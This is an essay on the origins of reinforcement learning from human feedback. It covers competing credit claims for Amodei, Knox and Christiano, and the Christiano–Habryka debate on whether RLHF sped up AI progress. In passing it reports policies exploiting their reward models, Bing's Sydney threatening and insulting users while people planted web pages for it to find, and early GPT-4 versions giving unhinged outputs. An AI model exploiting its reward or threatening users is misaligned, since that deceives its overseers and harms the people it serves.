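When OpenAI (2022) announced ChatGPT in November, it did not recount the history of the method. It said it had used "the same methods as InstructGPT", with slight differences in data collection. It cited the 2020 paper on summaries only in connection with a known fault, the tendency of a policy to exploit its reward model. Readers could follow a link to InstructGPT, and from that announcement they could trace the work as far back as 2017.

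The acknowledgements for ChatGPT list 87 people, beginning with John Schulman and including Leike, Lowe and Long Ouyang. Christiano and Amodei, who had both left OpenAI by then, are not listed.

Some popular explanations give InstructGPT more credit than OpenAI did. According to freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming, InstructGPT's success "pioneered many of the alignment techniques" that later became part of ChatGPT and GPT-4. If this means the techniques were new, it is false, because OpenAI had called RLHF an existing technique. But InstructGPT's success probably did persuade others to adopt the techniques.

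### Co-inventors and pioneers

Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, is "the co-inventor of reinforcement learning from human feedback", according to his website. The site does not name another inventor, and "the" suggests there were only two.

Amodei contributed substantially to the work, co-writing the 2017 paper and OpenAI's 2019 and 2020 papers on language. Under a definition narrow enough to make the 2017 paper the first example of RLHF, he is one of six co-inventors. But calling him an inventor of RLHF is wrong under any definition that TAMER or the Paris group's method meets. It also claims more than the 2017 announcement he co-wrote, which presented the work as scaling up an approach that others had explored.

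Other organisations also call Amodei a co-inventor of RLHF. The World Economic Forum's short biography, *Dario Amodei*, does so twice. It first states that he "co-invented" RLHF, and a later passage matches his website word for word. The Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, has a biography also titled *Dario Amodei*, which calls him "the co-inventor" and adds that the method has helped to create reliable and controllable models, including Anthropic's. The three biographies share so much wording that they probably come from a single text, so they should not count as independent sources.

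The World Economic Forum also describes Amodei as "co-creator of ChatGPT". This is false in any ordinary sense. He is not among the 87 people OpenAI thanked, and he was already at Anthropic when the model behind ChatGPT finished training in early 2022. He had led the development of its predecessors GPT-2 and GPT-3, but by that standard everyone who worked on those models was a co-creator of ChatGPT.

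Brad Knox's biographies make a competing claim. *Brad Knox*, a staff page at UT Austin, where he and Stone developed TAMER, credits him with "pioneering work" on RLHF. On a page also titled *Brad Knox* at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, Knox himself writes that his dissertation "pioneered" RLHF and that the approach is "now a key training step" for large language models.

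The first part of Knox's statement is reasonable if RLHF includes learning from ratings, but it leaves out both the earlier experiments with Cobot and Stone, who co-wrote the work on TAMER. The second part suggests that the training of language models derives from the dissertation. The evidence for that is much weaker, since OpenAI's three papers on language do not cite TAMER.

Both men apply the name in retrospect, and both had reasons to emphasise the connection. A chief executive's biography is partly publicity for the company, and Knox was explaining why he cares about existential safety.

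The two sides make parallel claims without responding to each other. Knox's statement doesn't mention OpenAI, DeepMind or Amodei, and Amodei's biographies don't mention Knox or Stone. The word "pioneer" makes it easier for both claims to stand, because a field can have many pioneers. "Co-inventor" is harder to reconcile with other claims, since it implies that the method did not exist before the inventors made it.

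Knox has also worked on the kind of feedback that OpenAI and DeepMind used. According to the Future of Life Institute page, in three of his papers he questions an assumption in current RLHF about what leads people to prefer one behaviour to another. He calls the assumption "previously unexamined", which slightly overstates it, because a referee of the 2017 paper had already suggested that people might judge a clip partly by where it seems to be leading.

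### Christiano before and after ChatGPT

In December 2021, less than a year before ChatGPT's release, Filan (2021) introduced Paul Christiano on a podcast about AI safety. Filan mentioned Christiano's doctorate in learning theory, his leadership of OpenAI's language model alignment team, his advisory roles and a mathematics programme he had co-founded for high school students. He did not mention RLHF, although Christiano was the first author of the 2017 paper.

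By 2023, RLHF had become the main thing to ask Paul Christiano about his past work. In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Patel told listeners that Christiano had "led the invention" of RLHF at OpenAI. He later called it "something you developed", in a chapter of the recording titled "How Paul invented RLHF". "Led the invention" implies that other people took part, but the chapter title names only Christiano.

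Christiano claimed less for his work than the question implied. He said that it was exciting "to have worked on" something with real-world impact, that RLHF was very simple compared to many things, and that he had mostly sped up something he expected to happen anyway.

Christiano is even more modest on his own website, where he gives a short description of his career that mentions running the language model alignment team but not RLHF. The most exact description of his role comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and that he used to advise. In *Paul Christiano*, METR credits him with leading the research on "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences". Readers can check that claim without settling what RLHF is or who had the idea first.

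In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The foundation's announcement was carefully worded, but the press described his role more freely. The story by the news site TechCrunch survives in a Jordanian reprint, Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026). Two days after the announcement, Сизов (2026) published a Ukrainian version, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), is so similar to TechCrunch's that it is probably a retelling. Newsweek described Christiano again in November, in Gibbs's *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (2026), which reported on a lecture he had given in Toronto.

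| Account | Christiano's role in RLHF | Who developed it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | "contributed foundational work" | Not stated |
| TechCrunch, in Ammon News | "one of the people behind" it | Christiano, while at OpenAI |
| Сизов, in Ukrainian | One of its developers | Christiano, while at OpenAI |
| 凤凰网, in Chinese | One of its pioneers | Christiano, with added emphasis on him, while at OpenAI |
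| Gibbs, in Newsweek | "co-creator" | Not stated |

TechCrunch's sentence first presents Christiano as one of several people, then as the only developer. The Chinese version strengthens both halves by calling him a "pioneer", which suggests he was early, and by using a phrase meaning roughly "it was he who" to single him out as the developer. These accounts are right about what Christiano did, except that he had set out much of the plan in essays before he began working full-time at OpenAI. None of them mentions any earlier work, his co-authors or DeepMind.

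### Why the story narrowed

ChatGPT's fame explains much of this. People had little reason to claim credit for a technique for training simulated robots, or to give anyone else credit for it, until it had produced something famous. Filan and Patel introduced the same person on their podcasts about two years apart, and only Patel, speaking after ChatGPT's release, mentioned RLHF. Two podcasts with different hosts and audiences are weak evidence by themselves, but Knox's statement also describes the method's importance in terms of language models.

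Fame does not explain why the accounts leave out earlier work, however, because DeepMind and The Register left it out in 2017, when few people outside the field were interested in the method. Fame better explains why later accounts omit DeepMind, which was the first to announce the 2017 paper and employed half its authors. Neither of OpenAI's 2022 announcements mentions DeepMind, and nor do the 2026 news stories. DeepMind was large and well known, so obscurity cannot be the reason. More probably, writers were looking for the origin of ChatGPT, which belonged to OpenAI.

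Lack of space is a weaker excuse than it seems. OpenAI acknowledged earlier systems in ten words in 2017, METR described Christiano's role exactly in part of a sentence, and the InstructGPT announcement had room for 20 references. But biographies and chapter headings need a noun for the person, and "co-inventor" is more convenient than "co-author of a paper that scaled up an existing approach". Patel's shorter wording, for example, made a stronger claim than the longer version.

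Institutions' interests influence which facts people hear. The University of Texas credits its own researcher, OpenAI cites its own papers, and the Business Roundtable connects the method to Anthropic's products. But self-interest did not always lead to exaggeration. OpenAI called RLHF an existing technique when announcing a product based on it. The OpenAI Foundation was also more careful about its new board member than journalists were, although the journalists had nothing obvious to gain.

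This selection has hurt Akrour's group most. The 2017 paper credits the group with the basic approach, but none of these announcements, biographies and news stories names Akrour. Knox at least has a university page and a public statement that make the case for TAMER. Akrour has argued in lecture slides that RLHF is another name for preference-based reinforcement learning, but the slides have a much smaller audience than Newsweek.

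Some writers have also confused the people who made the method work at scale with the people who invented it. Shekhar, in *What is Deep RL from Human Preferences?*, says the 2017 paper "started it all" and is "the origin of RLHF". That paper credits the approach to earlier researchers, so the claim is false unless RLHF is defined narrowly enough to exclude their work. Someone who works backwards from ChatGPT can easily make this mistake, because OpenAI's 2022 announcements lead to the 2017 paper and to nothing older.

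## Whether it would have happened without the AI safety researchers

Christiano has said that he mostly sped up something that would have happened anyway. If he is right, he deserves less credit for RLHF than the press gives him, and also less blame. Some people who worry about powerful AI think RLHF did harm by making language models more profitable, which brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano (2023) answered them in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, posted on the forum LessWrong in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, challenged him in the comments.

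Without OpenAI's safety researchers, RLHF might have reached chatbots years later. This argument for crediting them has little to do with who came first, since it could hold even if TAMER had preceded their work in every respect.

### Christiano's case

Christiano saw RLHF as groundwork for methods such as debate, which would also depend on expensive human judgements. He thought it was hard to interest people in the ways RLHF might fail before anyone had built it.

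He accepted that the work had a cost, since a model that does what people want is worth more money. He thought the cost was small, for four reasons:

- RLHF added little to profits at the time. Fine-tuning on good examples worked nearly as well, and cruder fixes could deal with many obvious faults.
- RLHF would become more valuable as models improved, but more people would then have a reason to develop it. In the comments he wrote that it "was definitely going to be done sooner or later".
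- Safety researchers were a small part of the field and were not trying to speed it up, so they probably accounted for little of its progress.
- Much of any delay would have been temporary. People would have underestimated language models for longer, then moved faster once they found out what the models could do.

Christiano also thought John Schulman would probably have done the work without the safety team's help, using RLHF or "something else equally good". Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. He led the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT, according to Kara Manke of the University of California, Berkeley.

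In a footnote added long afterwards, Christiano estimated his own influence, calling the numbers wild guesses. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 made him one of the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not one of the top ten. He also guessed that it sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. The last two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days, but he gave no calculation for either.

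### Habryka's objections

In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka wrote that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He said ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He estimated that these effects were equivalent to about $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities, and attributed most of that to RLHF.

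Habryka also denied that anyone else was about to adopt RLHF. He wrote that a year and a half had passed since GPT-3's release and that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF pipeline except Anthropic, which he discounted because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. (His figure fits InstructGPT better than ChatGPT, which came out almost two and a half years after GPT-3.) Habryka guessed that Schulman, who was also motivated by safety, would have dropped RLHF if Christiano had argued forcefully that it was removing an obstacle to commercial use. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

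Schulman's history partly supports each of them. He co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Christiano and Amodei in 2016, so he is not an independent case. But he told Patel in 2024 that GPT-2 had not fully convinced him, and that he and his team changed direction only after GPT-3. This fits Christiano's account of his motives, but it doesn't show that he would have developed RLHF for text himself, because his colleagues at OpenAI had already done it by then.

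Habryka's most awkward objection was that the people he argued with had been inconsistent. For two years he had been telling them that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models, and they had replied that if it did, companies would already be working on it. Yet they also said that their own work mattered because it might not happen otherwise. Habryka recalled Christiano taking a similar line, though he said he might be misremembering. Christiano answered that he had never thought RLHF would not happen. He said his team had worked on it before it mattered commercially, and companies would have taken it up once it did. The two claims are compatible only if companies would have recognised the need quickly and had the expertise to act on it.

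### How much ChatGPT owed to RLHF

Habryka's first premise was too strong. OpenAI built ChatGPT on GPT-3.5, a considerably better model than the GPT-3 of 2020. OpenAI also added conversational data to the training data. In MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built from the people who made it* (2023), Liam Fedus of OpenAI says this "had a big positive impact".

Schulman told Patel that labellers for the earlier models had a vague task, which was to judge whether a model had completed a text helpfully. Most people already have an idea of how a helpful robot should behave in conversation, so labellers could judge conversations more coherently. The conversational format improved the human feedback, but it would probably have helped with other training methods too.

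Christiano gave three reasons for ChatGPT's impact that had little to do with RLHF: ordinary users interacted with it directly, it was easy to access, and people had not noticed how far language models had come. He thought supervised learning on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. Habryka replied that such dialogues would have been much harder to produce, and that RLHF gave OpenAI finer control over the model's responses, including on controversial subjects.

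#### Two models from the same base

The closest thing to an experiment was a comparison of two OpenAI models that started from GPT-3.5, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning, partly on answers that people had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with PPO and a reward model. Christiano had seen direct comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement.

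Users in the discussion disagreed about the size of the difference. One, who had worked with OpenAI's models most days for about a year, found that the big improvement came with 002 and that the gain from 002 to 003 was much less clear. Another pointed out that the older model in that comparison was based on GPT-3, so the big improvement came partly from a better base model. A third had little success holding interesting conversations with 002 and found ChatGPT much better on the day it came out.

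Even a clean comparison of these two models would only show roughly what a reward model and reinforcement learning add once a company is already collecting ratings. It would not show what would have happened without human feedback, because people's ratings helped to train both models, and under the broad definition 002 is an example of RLHF.

The 73% preference for InstructGPT over a model trained only on written answers suggests a larger effect than "modest". But that other model had only one round of imitation training. Patel asked Schulman whether an outsider could have made ChatGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3.5. He said that one round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough, but that people could have got "pretty close", with some difficulty, by repeatedly correcting the model's own answers and training it on the corrections. He added that this process looks a bit more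 like reinforcement learning.

#### Sydney

In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot for its search engine Bing. It sometimes called itself Sydney, and it threatened and insulted some users. Habryka thought Sydney gave him better evidence. The writer Gwern Branwen had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF, using the next best method. If so, Habryka argued, companies needed RLHF to make a chatbot they could sell.

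Gwern himself warned that Sydney differed from ChatGPT in other ways, since it could search the web and users were planting pages for it to find. But he thought average scores on ordinary tests could hide the kind of difference that mattered, because a large company cares about the worst things its chatbot will say when provoked. Another participant thought Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly, because it repeated itself in ways that 002 and Google's LaMDA did not, though neither used RLHF. Habryka conceded that poor data was a plausible explanation, but offered to bet that Microsoft could not bring Sydney up to ChatGPT's standard with supervised training alone.

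Schulman's later account further weakens the inference from Sydney. OpenAI trained its first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 with its whole instruction-following system, which he called the company's flagship reinforcement learning effort. These models were sometimes amazing, but they also made things up and gave some "pretty unhinged outputs". So a chatbot could behave erratically even after RLHF training, and the conversational models were more sensible partly because of their data.

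The best version of Habryka's argument is probably that RLHF does more to prevent bad answers than to improve good ones, as another participant suggested. Bad answers can stop a company from releasing a product. The comparisons of 002 and 003 mostly concerned ordinary use, so they provide little evidence on this point.

#### Later alternatives

Developers have since found simpler ways to train on human preferences. Meta used PPO for Llama 2 in 2023 but switched to direct preference optimization for Llama 3 in 2024. This supports Christiano's view that reinforcement learning itself was replaceable. It is weaker evidence that companies could have done without the safety researchers' work, because direct preference optimization still needs people to compare answers and starts from OpenAI's objective.

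### Who else was working on it

Habryka asked for examples of RLHF teams that did not descend from Christiano's. *Transforming Human Interactions with AI via Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback RLHF* (2023) names OpenAI's ChatGPT, DeepMind's Sparrow and Anthropic's Claude as chatbots that brought the method to public attention. DeepMind published its work on Sparrow in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, and in March had used RLHF to train a model that supports its answers with quotations. Habryka was therefore wrong that only Anthropic had a pipeline. But Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's language team before moving to DeepMind, co-wrote both DeepMind papers, so they are not independent evidence either.

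| Laboratory | Early work on general language models | Connection to OpenAI's safety researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | RLHF paper, April 2022 | Founded by former OpenAI staff, including Amodei |
| DeepMind | Sparrow, September 2022 | Irving co-wrote the paper |
| Google | LaMDA, January 2022, fine-tuned on human ratings without reinforcement learning | No comparable link |
| Meta | Llama 2, July 2023, with RLHF | No comparable link, but it followed ChatGPT |

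Google's work is the most useful guide to what might have happened without the AI safety researchers. Google had a capable chatbot before OpenAI did, and used people's ratings to improve its answers. Schulman remembers LaMDA and its predecessor, Meena, as more for fun than for practical help, with the model pretending to be some character. Google had not released a general chatbot to the public when ChatGPT appeared. It built its chatbot without RLHF, but that doesn't show that a company without RLHF would have released one in 2022.

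Better evidence for inevitability comes from outside the large laboratories. By 2019, two groups working on translation and summaries had combined a learned reward model with reinforcement learning for their own reasons. They lacked OpenAI's models and its budget for labellers, but a company that wanted to use their methods could have supplied both. Someone would therefore very likely have applied RLHF to a general language model eventually. The delay is much harder to estimate, and could plausibly have been anything from a few months to a few years.

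Without the safety researchers, their work on language models would have been missing too, not just RLHF. Christiano considers that work a stronger argument that they did harm than their work on human feedback. Amodei has since said that his team at OpenAI scaled up language models because the earlier ones were not capable enough for RLHF. Radford's original GPT was unconnected to safety, so language models would still have existed. But without Amodei's team there might have been no GPT-3 in 2020, and other developers would have had less reason to want RLHF.

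### From dollars to days

Christiano initially objected that if ChatGPT alone accounted for $10 billion of investment, and people made similar claims for Google's decisions, Microsoft's willingness to invest and the invention of the transformer, the effects would add up to far more than the actual variation in investment. Habryka responded with a rough estimate that total investment in AI in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion. He suggested that about half of that might vary from year to year, and that about half of the variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, might depend on how well products did. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8% to 20% of this.

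Christiano was willing to accept $10 billion as a share of such a large total. He also corrected his own objection by noting that the typical effects of independent causes do not simply add up, because some raise investment while others lower it. Instead, the squares of the effects add up. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes can each move it by $10 billion, since 100 × 10² = 100².

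They still disagreed about how much ChatGPT had sped up the arrival of human-level AI. Christiano estimated that without ChatGPT's release, human-level AI would arrive one to four weeks later, while Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks. Habryka thought that the money ChatGPT drew in would go more directly towards such systems than most investment in AI, and he considered it possible that the race between Google and Microsoft would have much larger effects. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make RLHF's share at least four to eight weeks. Both estimates are informal guesses, but even Habryka's is only a few months.

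Neither figure measures what would have changed without Christiano, because someone else might have produced a similar system a little later. He told Patel in October 2023 that if ChatGPT had not caused a sensation, GPT-4 might well have done so. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before it released ChatGPT, and released GPT-4 in March 2023. If GPT-4 would have had the same effect, ChatGPT brought public attention forward by less than four months. But OpenAI used RLHF for GPT-4 too, so this comparison doesn't show what would have happened without RLHF.

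### Credit and blame

Another participant argued that either others would have developed RLHF anyway, in which case Christiano's work made no difference, or they would not have, in which case he was responsible for the harm it did by making AI more capable. Christiano replied that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that this is the main effect of most work in science and engineering. By the participant's reasoning, scaling up language models would also make no difference to the arrival of powerful AI, because somebody would have done it eventually.

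He is right that the researchers could have had an effect even if RLHF was inevitable. But if their effect was to make it arrive sooner, they brought forward the harm as well as the benefit. Someone who claims to have given safety research a valuable head start cannot also say that RLHF would have arrived at the same time without them.

But the two effects need not be equal. Suppose that without Christiano's team, RLHF for text would have appeared in 2021 instead of 2019, and ChatGPT one month later. The team's work would then have given safety researchers two more years to study the method, while speeding up the industry by a month. This is the most favourable reading of Christiano's position, and it is coherent, because he had worked on RLHF before companies had much use for it.

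It does depend on somebody making good use of those two years. Christiano conceded that the strongest argument against the value of his work was that most follow-up methods did not work well with GPT-3. He had expected debate and similar techniques to give interesting results with models the size of Curie, one of GPT-3's smaller versions, but was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on something that worked with smaller models.

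The claim that the safety researchers did it differently is harder to assess. Christiano thought his team had steered developers away from cruder fixes and towards a clean, flexible method with a reward they could change. That may be true, but LaMDA and text-davinci-002 also learned from human ratings, so the likely alternatives were not so different.

Counterfactual credit also cannot be divided into shares. Another participant observed that if a company needed both its founders to exist, each can truthfully claim full credit, and their contributions add up to 200%. Christiano's plan, Radford's language models and Amodei's decision to scale them up may all have been necessary for RLHF to reach the public when it did. The same reasoning applies to blame, because if useful chatbots would have come later without Amodei, so would the investment they attracted.
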